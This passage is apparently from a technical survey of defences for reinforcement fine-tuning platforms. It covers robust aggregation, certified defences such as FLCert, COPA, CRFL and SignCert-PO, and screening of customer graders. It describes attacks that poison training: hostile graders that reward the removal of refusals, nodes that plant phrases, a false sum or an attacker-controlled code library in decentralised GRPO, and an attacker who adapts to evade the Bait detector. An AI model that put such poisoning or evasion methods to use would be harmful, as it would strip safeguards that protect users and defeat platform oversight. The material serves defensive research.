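In these experiments the attacker could change labels but otherwise followed the protocol, so it couldn't send −50.9 to control the average. Its update can differ from the honest average by at most A, which depends on the data. Peng and colleagues prove that the plain mean then has an error of order δ²A², where δ is the dishonest share. The error of a robust rule depends instead on ξ, the largest distance between an honest update and the honest average. If honest data differ so much that A and ξ are about equal, the errors compare as follows, in units of ξ² and ignoring constant factors.

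| Rule | Error | 10% dishonest | 40% dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | δ² | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 4 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The mean's error is of the best possible order here, and its error bound does not break down when the dishonest share reaches one half. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to networks without a server, where participants combine their models only with their neighbours'. A robust rule can fail there when one participant has many dishonest neighbours, whereas the error of a weighted mean depends on the dishonest share of the whole network.

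Rewards are also labels, attached to answers that the platform generated, so part of this result should carry over. If a platform trains one model on the graders of ten customers and calculates every update itself, a hostile customer can change only the scores, and GRPO's normalisation limits the advantages that any scores can produce. As long as the gradients are bounded too, A is finite, and the hostile customer can shift the average only by a limited amount. If all ten grade the same task and the hostile one reverses every score, the average keeps its honest direction but shrinks to 80% of its length. A median would do better in that case, because the honest graders agree. If the customers have very different tasks, the mean does better in theory.

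The theory bounds the error on the honest customers' tasks, but it does not cover effects on safety training. If nine customers train on tax forms and medical codes, their tasks may never test whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Their updates would then not counteract the tenth customer's effort to remove refusals.

A coordinate-wise median might block this attack, since nine of the ten updates would be close to zero for any weight that affects only refusals. For the same reason, it would block updates from an honest customer who was the only one teaching the model Welsh. Real language models don't separate skills so neatly by weight, and there seem to be no published tests of either rule against hostile rewards for such models.

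### Who gets a vote in fine-tuning

An ordinary fine-tuning job has only one voter, so the dishonest share is either 0% or 100%, and none of the rules above applies. Even if the customer combines five graders, they count as one voter.

A platform that pooled many customers' jobs would have more voters, but the services described earlier train a separate model for each customer. Pooling would also give hostile customers a reason to open extra accounts. Majority voting among accounts protects the model only if the platform can tell how many people control them, so it would again need the identity checks discussed earlier.

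Panels of models that score the same answer are a more practical source of votes. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) compared ways of combining scores from up to 13 open-weight judges, which rated answers on several qualities. The smallest judge produced unreadable output on up to a third of the prompts in one multilingual test, and the software recorded each failure as a score of zero. The researchers also deliberately corrupted up to half of the scores.

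One recommended way to combine the judges' ratings is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With 30% of scores corrupted, three judges with 38 billion parameters in total beat a single judge with 675 billion by a factor of 1.31. When the errors were only random noise, plain averaging worked better.

Such a panel is weaker when its judges fail together. If five judges each fail on 20% of answers, independently of one another, a majority fails on the same answer about 6% of the time. If they always fail together, a majority fails 20% of the time. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.5 between judges' failures in their panels, so five judges provide less protection than five independent ones would.

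A panel can protect an honest customer from an intruder who takes over one judge, if the same intruder can't also take over most of the others. If the customer is malicious, the platform would have to choose the judges itself. Their scores would replace the customer's grader rather than outvote it, and the panel would need to understand the customer's specialist task.

Human annotators train a reward model by choosing between pairs of answers. If a company recruits annotators separately and has several of them judge each pair, honest annotators can outvote a dishonest one. With only one judgement per pair, nobody can outvote a dishonest annotator.

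### Attacks on decentralised GRPO

In decentralised GRPO, several parties, or nodes, train language models together by sending each other the answers their models generate. Each node scores all the answers with the same reward function, which usually checks the format and the final result, and then updates its own copy of the model. This arrangement suits computers in different places because sending text takes far less bandwidth than sending updates to billions of weights.

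*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies training in which a dishonest node supplies a quarter of the answers. The node corrupts its answers while the rewards stay honest, the reverse of a fine-tuning service with a hostile grader. Its answers reach the correct result and earn full reward, but also contain something unwanted. Because GRPO reinforces whole answers, the honest nodes learn the unwanted part too.

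The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters for 100 rounds on mathematics and coding tasks. In one experiment, the dishonest node inserted an irrelevant phrase, which appeared in nearly all the honest models' answers within 40 rounds. In a second, the false sum 2 + 2 = 5 spread to about 90% of the relevant answers. In a third, more than half of the programs loaded an outside code library that an attacker could control. A fourth attack used only correct but long-winded solutions and more than doubled the length of the honest models' answers.

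A robust rule for combining scores wouldn't have stopped any of this, because nobody falsified a score. Blagoev and colleagues also reject discarding answers with unusual rewards. Early in training, a model may solve a problem only once in twelve attempts, and discarding outliers would remove the one success it needs to learn from.

They tested two filters that examine the text instead. The one that needs less compute checks whether the shared model could plausibly have written each token, meaning the token is among its 50 most likely choices. This filter stopped the inserted phrase and the code library. It missed the false sum, probably because "5" was among the 50 most likely continuations, and it missed the long answers because the model had written them. It also requires all nodes to run the same model.

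The other filter uses a separate model with 14 billion parameters to judge each answer, and gives a reward of zero to any classified as malicious. It completely stopped the phrase and the code library. The false sum spread until about round 50, and then the honest models unlearned it. The long answers got through again, and Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit for each task. The judge also penalized honest participants, rejecting about a quarter of the good solutions in a separate test. A larger judge accepted nearly all of those solutions but let through 37% of the answers with the inserted phrase, compared with about 4% for the smaller one.

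The attacks work only if a participant can submit text that the shared model didn't write. Customers of Bedrock and Microsoft's service can't do this, because those services generate the answers themselves. Tinker lets customers submit such text, but each trains only their own model.

### Honest minorities

The five scores in the first example could also come from five honest people. Suppose they rate how offensive a joke is, and the two who give it a 1 belong to the group it mocks. The median is still 0.2. Because the scores are the same, any rule that overrules the two dishonest graders in the first example also overrules these two people.

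The problem also arises outside matters of taste. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), which studies groups of cooperating AI agents, points out that an honest specialist can be an outlier because it saw information the others didn't.

Taking the median of five people's ratings on thousands of jokes would overrule the same two people every time they disagreed with the other three, and the finished model would not reflect their views. Most people accept majority decisions, but that acceptance may not extend to this case, because people who lose one election may win the next.

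The platform could use the mean for such questions instead. Under the mean, two people out of five have 40% of the influence, and a fixed range of scores stops any one person from taking more than their share. Peng and colleagues' result partly supports this, because it covers cases where attackers can change only labels and honest participants differ widely. But dishonest participants also get their share of influence, which may be tolerable for ratings of jokes but not for ratings of instructions for making a weapon.

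The right rule may also depend on why the platform asks people. The full title of *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) names three possible roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority. If annotators provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a program works, a lone dissenter is probably mistaken, and somebody can check the answer. If they have authority to decide how a model should behave, discarding a sincere vote takes that authority away. Many questions mix the two. For example, rating a joke can involve deciding whether it refers to a stereotype, which is largely a matter of fact, and how much that matters, which is not.

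Another reply is to let only the people who know about a question vote on it. Maity and Mitra do something similar in an extension of their method, where each participant observes only some situations. For each situation, the server relies on the participants who have data about it, and the guarantee requires enough of them to be honest. For the joke, this would mean asking five members of the group it mocks and taking the median of their scores. One dishonest member couldn't change the median much if the others broadly agreed. But somebody has to decide who belongs to the group, and an attacker could control the median if just three of the five were false members.

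## Certified defences: what the proofs cover

Byzantine-robust rules limit how far dishonest participants can move a model's weights, but even a small move can change an answer. Certified defences aim to protect something closer to what users see. A certificate has three parts: the set of attacks it covers, the output it protects, and a limit on how much the attacks can change that output. For example, a network of 20 hospitals might have a proof that nothing three of them do during training (the attacks) can change the model's diagnosis of a particular scan (the output) at all (the limit).

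A correct proof can still be useless to a platform if its assumptions exclude the likely attackers or if it protects an output other than the one that matters.

Surviving a test is weaker evidence than a certificate. Fan and colleagues' filter, for example, withstood every attack its designers tried but failed against a later one by Fang and colleagues. The worst-case damage lies between the damage done by the strongest tested attack and the certified limit. If the two are far apart, the attacks may have been weak or the limit too high.

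Many certificates guarantee that an attacked model gives the same output as an unattacked one, whether or not that output is good. If the unattacked model would have helped with a dangerous request, the attacked model is guaranteed to help too.

### Letting separate models vote

The simplest way to get a certificate is to keep dishonest participants away from most of the training. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) splits the participants in federated learning into groups, trains a separate model on each group, and has the models vote on every input. A dishonest participant can corrupt its own group's model in any way but can't affect the others. The server assigns participants to groups by hashing their user IDs with a fixed formula whose results look random. Participants can't change their IDs after registering, so they can't choose their group.

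Suppose that 14 of 20 models classify a message as fraud and 6 classify it as harmless. At worst, a corrupted group takes one vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. After three corrupted groups the vote is 11 to 9, and fraud still wins. After four it is 10 to 10, and the result depends on the rule for ties. So the majority survives three corrupted groups for certain, and four if ties go to the original winner. In general,

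groups tolerated = (votes for winner − votes for runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The formula holds whatever the attackers do and however the groups train their models.

The guarantee also covers attacks that have already happened, even if the server hasn't detected them. If the server counts 14 votes to 6 and at most three groups are corrupt, an honest vote would have had the same winner.

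The proof does not hold if one provider is present in every group, because that provider could change all 20 votes. An attacker with several accounts could also overturn the 14–6 vote if those accounts are spread across four or more groups.

Groups can also overlap. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) describes an earlier method that draws them at random. Thirty participants form 435 possible pairs. If eight participants are dishonest, 231 pairs (53%) contain only honest members, so the result of a unanimous vote would not change. If nine are dishonest, only 48% of pairs are fully honest, and no result is guaranteed. Cao and colleagues tested this arrangement on smartphone movement data from 30 people and could still certify some predictions with up to eight of them dishonest.

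The main results are for recognising handwritten digits. With 1,000 participants, 100 of them dishonest, split into 500 groups, the models had a certified accuracy of 81%, meaning that for 81% of the test images, the vote was correct and no attack by 100 participants could have changed it. When the participants' data differed more, the figure was at most 74%. With ordinary averaging, certified accuracy is zero as soon as one participant is dishonest. With more groups, the vote can tolerate more dishonest participants, but each model learns from less data and makes more mistakes even without an attack.

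### Voting on actions

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to offline reinforcement learning, where the learner trains only on a fixed log of trajectories, each a series of situations, actions and rewards. The attacker may add, remove or replace a limited number of trajectories. COPA divides the trajectories into partitions, trains a policy on each, and has the policies vote on what to do.

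COPA's basic certificate guarantees that the vote in a given situation produces the same action as it would without the attack. With a 14–6 vote, adding or removing up to three trajectories cannot change the action. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old version may leave one partition and the new version enter another. Altering a reward replaces the trajectory that contains it, so with the same vote, the certificate covers altered rewards in only one trajectory.

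COPA can also guarantee a minimum total reward when the finished policy runs in an uncorrupted environment. The algorithm works out which actions the attacker could cause in each situation, follows all the resulting paths, and takes the lowest total. This calculation protects against attacks that target a few decisive moments. In the video game Pong, for example, one bad move when the ball is close to the paddle loses the point. Wu and colleagues make such moments safer by adding up the votes from several recent situations, since a good move is often still good a moment later.

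The proofs cover policies in three environments with a limited set of possible actions. Neither the calculation nor the method of adding up votes is easy to apply to language. The next word in a sentence is rarely the same as the last one, so votes on earlier words are little help in predicting it. The number of possible answers also grows exponentially with length. If an attacker could cause either of two tokens at each of 100 positions, the algorithm would have to follow about 10³⁰ answers.

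### Clipping the weights and adding noise

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies a single shared model without splitting up the participants. It defends against backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger. For example, a backdoored model might recognise other cars correctly but label any car with a certain stripe a bird.

In each training round, the server averages the updates as usual, scales down the weights if their overall size exceeds a limit ρ, and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote over their outputs. If an attack has moved the weights only a little compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the attacked model are almost the same as those of a clean model, and both votes give the same result.

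The prediction is safe if the backdoor changes each poisoned example by less than a certain radius, given by

radius² = σ² × V / (2 × R × S × D)

Here R is the number of attackers and S measures how strongly their data and updates can move the model. V depends on the shares of the vote for the winner, p, and the runner-up, q:

V = −ln(1 − (√p − √q)²)

With shares of 70% and 10%, V is about 0.32. With 90% and 5%, it is about 0.75, which makes the radius about 1.5 times as large.

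D starts at 1 and shrinks with every clean round after the attack, because honest training and fresh noise gradually remove the backdoor. If ρ equals σ, each clean round multiplies D by 0.68, and ten rounds reduce it to about 0.02. But Cao and colleagues report that the method's default settings are a limit ρ of 15 and noise σ of 0.01. At those settings D stays at almost exactly 1, so later clean rounds add almost nothing to the certified radius.

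More noise also increases the radius but makes the model less accurate. In a test in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), adding enough noise to stop a backdoor attack in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy on its main task by nearly half.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. All the attackers must act in the same round, although Xie and colleagues expect they could extend the proof to attacks at regular intervals. The loss must be convex, or bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could end up. This is true of logistic regression, the simple model they tested on loan records and handwritten characters, but not of language models. The changes to the data must also be small. Cao and colleagues point out that a single dishonest participant can break the guarantee, because it can change its own data as much as it likes.

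A limit on the size of changes is more realistic for rewards, which usually have a fixed range. But a hostile grader can change rewards in every round, and the model's training loss isn't convex.

### Differential privacy and large numbers of records

Differential privacy adds noise to training so that nobody can learn much about any one record from the finished model. It also limits how much one poisoned record can do. For any two datasets that differ in a single record, and any possible outcome of training,

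probability with one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability with the other

where a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, one record can raise the probability of an outcome by at most a factor of 1.105.

Applying the inequality k times, with one record changed each time, covers k changed records. The factors multiply to give e^(kε). The table shows the resulting bound for a harmful outcome that has a 1% chance with clean data.

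| Poisoned records | Factor, with ε = 0.1 | Highest possible chance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 40 | 55 | 55% |
| 100 | 22,000 | No useful limit |
| 10,000 | About 10⁴³⁴ | No useful limit |

If the platform chose a much smaller ε, such as 0.0001, 10,000 records could change a probability by a factor of at most 2.7. But that limit applies to honest records too. If a customer supplies all 10,000 and the model would solve a certain problem 10% of the time without them, training cannot raise its success rate above 27%. No noise setting can both protect the model from everything a sole customer sends and let it learn that customer's task.

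The bound is tighter if the protected record is everything one participant supplies. One hostile hospital among many could then change any probability by at most a factor of e^ε, however many scores it falsified. Xie and colleagues note that this kind of privacy generally needs more noise than their own method, so the model loses more accuracy.

### Attackers who adapt

COPA's proof covers a fixed log, but in reinforcement fine-tuning the model's answers change as it learns, and a grader can respond to them. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a certificate for this kind of attacker. The learner receives data points one at a time, each with a fixed probability of being poisoned. The attacker can see everything the learner has done so far before choosing what to send.

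The certificate limits the learner's average loss over a very long run. It uses a function λ, which assigns a number to every possible setting θ of the learner's weights:

average loss ≤ the largest possible value of [ loss(θ) + expected λ(θ′) − λ(θ) ]

where θ′ stands for the weights after the next update. The maximum covers all weights and everything the attacker is allowed to send. Over many steps, the λ added at one step cancels the λ subtracted at the next. Only the first and last remain, and their effect on the average shrinks to nothing. Any λ gives a valid limit, though a badly chosen one gives a limit too high to be useful.

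Suppose a learner estimates the average score of a bad answer, which honest graders always score 0. Each score has a 5% chance of coming from an attacker, who can send any z up to 1, and the learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new score. Let the loss be the estimate θ, and choose λ(θ) = 10θ. The next estimate is 0.9θ + 0.005z on average, so the expression in brackets becomes θ + 9θ + 0.05z − 10θ, which is 0.05z. The long-run average estimate therefore can't exceed 0.05, however the attacker reacts. If the attacker supplies every score, the same calculation gives a limit of 1, which the estimate could never exceed anyway.

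Bose and colleagues computed limits on the damage an attacker could do by poisoning 1% to 5% of the data for linear models that sort images into two classes. Three kinds of attack always did less damage than these limits.

They also tested the method on HelpSteer, a dataset of scored answers used to make language models more helpful. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, turned each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. They reduced each list to 30 numbers and trained a linear reward model on these, with separate tests for helpfulness and correctness. Poor choices of learning rate and strength of regularisation, which keeps the weights small, left the reward model much more open to attack. The certificate can therefore help an honest customer choose settings before training a grader on feedback from strangers.

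For HelpSteer, the proof covers the average loss of a reward model with about 30 weights. It doesn't cover a language model trained on that reward model's scores, and Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work.

### How easily an advantage changes sign

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much a reward model would have to change to flip the sign of an answer's advantage and so reverse the direction of training on that answer. Their method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to answers whose advantage changes sign easily.

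The reward models they study turn each answer into a list of features h, then calculate a score in a last layer with weights w. If A is the answer's advantage and h̄ is the average of the features in its group, the sign is safe as long as w moves by less than

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The proof uses the fact that moving w by a vector d changes the advantage by d · (h − h̄), whose size is at most ‖d‖ × ‖h − h̄‖. Until ‖d‖ reaches Δ, the change is too small to cancel A. Ono and colleagues use a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. The same radius applies to standard GRPO, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the advantage's sign.

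Two answers can have the same advantage of 0.5 but different radii. If one is fairly typical of its group, at a distance of 2 from the average, its radius is 0.25. If the other is unusual, at a distance of 10, its radius is only 0.05. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where Δ is the answer's radius and ε (unrelated to the one in differential privacy) is the size of error the method allows for. If ε is 0.1, the typical answer keeps 60% of its advantage, but the unusual answer's advantage is multiplied by −1, so training suppresses an answer that the reward model favoured.

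The guarantee covers only changes to the last layer. If all of the reward model's weights can change, a smaller change may be enough to flip the sign, so Δ can overstate how robust an answer is. Δ is still informative, because when Ono and colleagues added random noise to all the weights of a billion-parameter reward model, answers with a larger Δ kept their sign more often (rank correlation 0.72).

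The proof does not cover SignCert-PO's effect on training, which was measured by experiment. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared the trained models' summaries with human ones. A model with a billion parameters won 21% of these comparisons after ordinary training and 60% with SignCert-PO. Part of the difference arose because ordinary training peaked at about 56% and then got worse. The benefit was much smaller for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which improved from 87% to 89% in a single run. SignCert-PO failed when the KL penalty was very weak.

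SignCert-PO is meant to counter reward hacking, not hostile graders. If a customer's reward model consistently prefers harmful answers, those answers can have a large Δ, and the method would reinforce them at nearly full strength. To use the method, the platform also needs the reward model's weights, which it doesn't have when the grader is a remote endpoint.

### How well the proofs fit fine-tuning

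The most serious mismatch is the share of the data that the attacker controls.

| Certificate | Attacks it allows for | What a sole hostile customer controls |
|---|---|---|
| FLCert | Fewer corrupted groups than half the winner's lead | Every group |
| COPA | A few changed trajectories in a fixed log | Every reward, in a log that grows during training |
| CRFL | Small changes to some participants' data, in one round | Every reward, in every round |
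| Differential privacy | A small number of changed records | Every record |
| Bose and colleagues | A small, fixed chance of poisoning each data point | Every data point |
| SignCert-PO | Small changes to a reward model's last layer | The whole reward model |

If a certificate guarantees that nothing the customer sends can change an output, the customer can't teach the model anything about that output. Better mathematics can't remove this conflict when the protected output is part of the customer's own task. A certificate against a sole customer therefore has to protect something the customer has no right to change, such as the model's refusal to help with weapons.

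Voting fits much better when several providers train a shared model. It works even against graders that adapt, because a provider confined to one group can't influence the other models, however it times its attack. The proof requires an untouched group to produce exactly the same model every time, so the platform would have to fix every random choice in training, including the sampling of the models' answers.

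Free text is harder to certify than class labels. Twenty models asked for a paragraph will write twenty different paragraphs, so there is no majority answer. The models could vote on one token at a time, and Cao and colleagues tested FLCert on predicting the next word in Reddit posts. But each certificate then covers only one word, given the words before it. If each token independently had a 99% chance of being safe, only about 13% of 200-token answers would be entirely safe.

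Training many models adds less computation than their number suggests, since each trains on only part of the data. In one of Cao and colleagues' tests, FLCert came within one percentage point of its best certified accuracy while each participant did no more work than in ordinary federated learning. Serving adds more, because every model has to process every input. That is manageable for a digit recogniser, but for a language model with 20 billion parameters, 20 voters would multiply the computing power needed for each answer by 20, and CRFL's noisy copies would multiply it by 1,000. Splitting the data also hurts small customers, since 1,000 prompts divided among 20 models leave only 50 for each.

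These methods protect outputs such as the label of a digit, a move in a game, the loss of a small reward model and the direction of a single update, which have little to do with values. A platform could protect something it cares about by having its models vote on whether to refuse a request, which reduces free text to two labels. But if there is only one customer, that customer's rewards would influence every model that votes.

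The customer's rewards can't change the original model, so the platform could use it as a filter, passing a request to the fine-tuned model only if the original would not refuse it. No reward could then change which requests the original model blocks. This guarantee is a full certificate and hardly needs a proof. However, the filter would also block a security laboratory that has permission to write exploits, and the guarantee would lapse once a customer downloaded the fine-tuned weights. The filter also wouldn't stop a model trained on wrong answers from giving dangerous medical advice, because the original model would not normally refuse an ordinary question about health.

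## Detecting a harmful grader before and during training

Even if a platform can't prove that a customer's rewards are harmless, it can try to recognise harmful ones and refuse to train on them. Before a job starts, it can inspect the prompts and, on some services, the grader's code or instructions. During training, it can also inspect the model's answers and their scores.

### Prompts, code and instructions

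Once a training or test file has passed OpenAI's automatic screening, the customer can reuse it without waiting. But Liu and colleagues' experiments showed that the same prompts can train a model either to refuse or to stop refusing, depending on the grader. A platform therefore has to check the grader for every job, even if it has already approved the file.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check for four kinds of content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the check finds harmful content above a fixed severity level, the job fails. Microsoft tells the customer which categories were responsible and doesn't charge for the job. The page covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the procedure for newer models may differ. Russinovich and colleagues' single prompt asks for misinformation, which is not among the four categories,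 so this check would probably not flag it.

According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, platforms can catch openly harmful data by screening uploads, but disguised data can get past them.

It also stops some honest customers. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) asked for help on a Microsoft forum after the check rejected a file for violent content. Ayala's organisation needed those examples to build a classifier, and Microsoft had already allowed it to change the content filters on its finished models. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a file as unsafe for GPT-4.1-mini after accepting it for GPT-3.5. The customer had run OpenAI's moderation model on the data with a very strict threshold, and it flagged nothing. Both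 accounts come only from the customers, who may have overlooked something in the files.

Reading the grader can reveal simple mistakes. In Microsoft's string check, for example, the setting "eq" rewards answers that match the reference text and "ne" rewards answers that don't, so using "ne" by mistake would reward every wrong answer. Instructions for a model grader are also easy to read but can be ambiguous. The instruction "Prefer answers that don't lecture the user" could come from a hospital that wants concise advice or from someone who wants to remove refusals.

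Running the grader is often more informative than reading it. OpenAI advises customers to check that a model grader ranks answers in the same order as human experts do. A platform could adapt this test to safety by writing a refusal and a harmful answer to each questionable prompt in the customer's file, then comparing the scores the grader gives them. With a hosted grader, the platform could do this before training starts.

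Testing the grader on two answers to every prompt in the file would be practical, because a training run has to grade several answers to each prompt anyway. Covering the possible answers is harder, because a grader that scores those two correctly may still reward another kind of harmful answer that the platform didn't think of.

### What a remote grader hides

A platform can test a remote grader by sending it answers to score, even though the platform can't read the grader's code. But the customer sees those answers and may recognise an obvious test. The customer can also change the grader later, so a good result before the job shows only how the grader behaved during the test.

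Extra detail in the grader's reply doesn't solve this. In an example from AWS, the customer's function returns a total score of 0.85, along with separate scores of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.8 for policy compliance. The customer's own code calculates these scores, so the one labelled "policy compliance" could measure anything. The breakdown can still help an honest customer find a fault.

To learn how a remote grader behaves during training, the platform has to test it then, using answers that the customer can't tell apart from the model's own.

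### Two cheap checks during training

The platform could resend the grader an answer it has already scored. If the grader is a deterministic program, a single changed score shows that something is wrong. Model graders need more care because, as Microsoft warns, their scores can vary between runs.

Suppose a model grader's scores for the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The platform saves 50 graded answers at the start of the job and has them graded again a day later. If the grader hasn't changed, the average difference has a standard error of 0.1 × √(2/50), or 0.02, so it should rarely exceed 0.06. A larger difference suggests that somebody has altered the grader.

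Platforms already collect much of the data needed to detect a harmful grader. OpenAI combines the prompts, answers and grades from each validation step into a record that the customer can inspect. *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning* (GinaLee, 2025) announced automatic evaluations at each checkpoint on Microsoft's service. According to its deprecation schedule, OpenAI was due to close its evaluation dashboard on 30 November 2026, but a platform can keep these records without one.

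Regrading is most useful for catching an intruder who takes over an honest customer's grader during a job. A grader that has rewarded harm from the start would pass, because its scores are consistent.

The platform could detect a harmful grader by running its own harm classifier on the model's answers and checking whether the grader gives the harmful ones higher scores. This is difficult early in training because a safety-trained model writes few harmful answers at first. Huang and colleagues' simulations used 16 prompts per batch and 24 answers per prompt, and about one prompt in five was harmful. If the model complied with 1% of the harmful requests, the platform would see fewer than one harmful answer per batch on average.

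A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers would raise seven or eight false alarms in the same batch of 384. The platform could wait for more data, but a hostile grader would be training the model while it waited. If the platform instead plants answers it already knows are harmful, it avoids both the wait and the need to classify them.

### How Bait works

Before the customer's fine-tuning job starts, a platform using Huang and colleagues' defence, Bait, trains a separate model to give harmful answers to harmful requests. In the experiments, the researchers trained this Bait model with different prompts and a different judge from those in the simulated attack, since a real platform wouldn't know which ones an attacker had chosen.

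For each prompt in the customer's job, the model writes a group of G answers. The platform then flips a coin. If it comes up heads, the platform replaces ε of the answers with probe responses, which are the Bait model's answers to the same prompt. By default, G is 24 and ε is 6. The platform sends all 24 answers to the grader without revealing which are probes.

When the scores come back, the platform calculates the reward divergence:

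δ = (average reward of the probes) − (average reward of the model's own answers)

If δ is zero or more, Bait treats the group as the work of a harmful grader and reverses every reward:

r̃ᵢ = −rᵢ if δ ≥ 0, and r̃ᵢ = rᵢ if δ < 0

The advantages then follow the usual GRPO formula, except that the mean and the standard deviation cover only the model's own answers:

Aᵢ = (r̃ᵢ − mean of the model's own r̃) / (standard deviation of the model's own r̃)

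The update also leaves out the probes:

loss = −(1/(G − ε)) × Σ Aᵢ × (average log-probability of the tokens in answer i)

where the sum runs over the model's own answers. Huang and colleagues exclude the probes because they would bias the estimate of the gradient, which assumes that the model wrote the answers it learns from. Excluding them also makes a missed detection less dangerous. Otherwise the platform would reinforce overtly harmful text that its own model had never written.

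For example, a smaller group of eight answers to a harmful request might contain two probes and six answers from the model, of which five are refusals and one is harmful. A hostile grader gives the probes 9 and 7, the refusals 0 each, and the model's harmful answer 6. The probes average 8 and the model's own answers average 1, so δ is 7 and Bait reverses the rewards. The harmful answer's reward becomes −6 and the refusals stay at 0. Across the model's six answers, the mean is now −1 and the standard deviation is √5, which gives the harmful answer an advantage of −2.24 and each refusal 0.45. The reversal changes the signs of the advantages but not their size, so training is just as strong but now favours refusals.

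The paper doesn't explain how the platform handles the customer's rewards when the coin flip comes up tails, in which case there are no probes and so no divergence to calculate. If the platform used those rewards unchanged, half of a hostile grader's groups would train the model towards harm, and most of the other half would train it back away from harm.

Huang and colleagues ran the defence on their own system, because Tinker doesn't let its customers make the changes that Bait needs.

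### Harm prevented and tasks learned

Bait kept the harmful score low in every test, with little effect on the ordinary task. The table compares results with and without the defence (lower harmful scores are better).

| Model | Ordinary task | Harmful score, no defence | Harmful score, Bait | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Card game | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
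| Qwen3-VL-2B | Card game | 37.1 | 9.5 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Card game | 13.9 | 8.4 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Card game | 11.2 | 7.0 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Household tasks | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Online shopping | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a harmful score of 6.75 before training, so the attack had almost no effect on it with Bait. Bait also protected against requests from other collections. On AdvBench, the harmful score rose from 0.8 to 1.3, compared with 14.7 without Bait. On HarmBench, it rose from 7.0 to 8.6, compared with 31.9 without Bait.

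Huang and colleagues also attacked with prompts from two collections that they hadn't used to train the Bait model. Bait reduced the harmful score by 7.9 points for one collection and 11.4 for the other, leaving both scores below 7. This matters because a platform can't prepare the Bait model for every harmful topic. Bait also worked equally well when the share of harmful prompts in the customer's data varied.

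The household and shopping results are less convincing. In these text simulations, the model might have to put a vase in a safe or find a product within a budget. Each result is an average of three runs that differed widely, with a reported spread of 11.5 points for household tasks and 14.0 for shopping. If these figures are standard deviations, at least one shopping run must have ended with a harmful score of about 30 or higher. Both tasks also used a smaller text-only model and three to four times as many training epochs as the card game, so it is unclear which difference weakened the protection.

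### Misses, false alarms and costs

Bait missed fewer than 10% of the groups that the harmful grader had scored, but it raised far more false alarms. At the start of training, it flagged up to about 75% of the groups from the card game, although a simple and correct rule had scored them.

The false alarms came from ties. The untrained model almost never won the card game, so its answers usually scored 0, and so did the probes. That made δ exactly zero, which Bait counts as an alarm. But when every answer in a group scores 0, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from that group whether or not the platform reverses the rewards. Once the model began to win, its answers scored higher than the probes and the false alarms declined.

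These alarms did little harm to training, but they would be poor grounds for banning a customer. A platform that wanted to count alarms as evidence should probably ignore groups whose scores are all the same, and doing so would not reduce its protection.

Bait increased the time per training step by only 3.8%, from 215.5 to 223.7 seconds. Most of the extra time went into generating answers. Memory use rose by 46.7%, from 99.1 to 145.4 GB per processor, because the Bait model stayed loaded throughout. The researchers suggest loading it only when needed.

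Probing a remote grader also creates a safety risk that the experiments don't measure. The platform must send its probes to the grader, so a customer who submits harmful questions would receive answers from a model that the platform had deliberately trained to be harmful. To prevent this, the platform would need probes that are obviously harmful in intent but contain no usable instructions. A grader that rewards useful detail might score such probes lower, which would make the grader harder to detect. If the platform hosts the grader, it can keep the probes on its own machines.

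### An attacker who knows about Bait

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how Bait works and tried to evade it. Missed detections rose from about 5% to about 30%, but the model didn't become more harmful. With the default of six probes, the final harmful score was 6.2, compared with 6.9 for an attacker who didn't try to evade Bait.

The evasion also weakened the attack. With no defence in place, the evasive attack produced a harmful score of 18.9, compared with 28.6 for the ordinary attack.

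The number of probes mattered more against this attacker:

| Probes in a group of 24 | Harmful score, ordinary attacker | Harmful score, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| 6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 12 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| 18 | 10.0 | 9.4 |

A single probe was enough against an ordinary attacker but gave much weaker protection against an informed one. Using more than six probes did not help and may have made results slightly worse, perhaps because it left the model fewer of its own answers to learn from.

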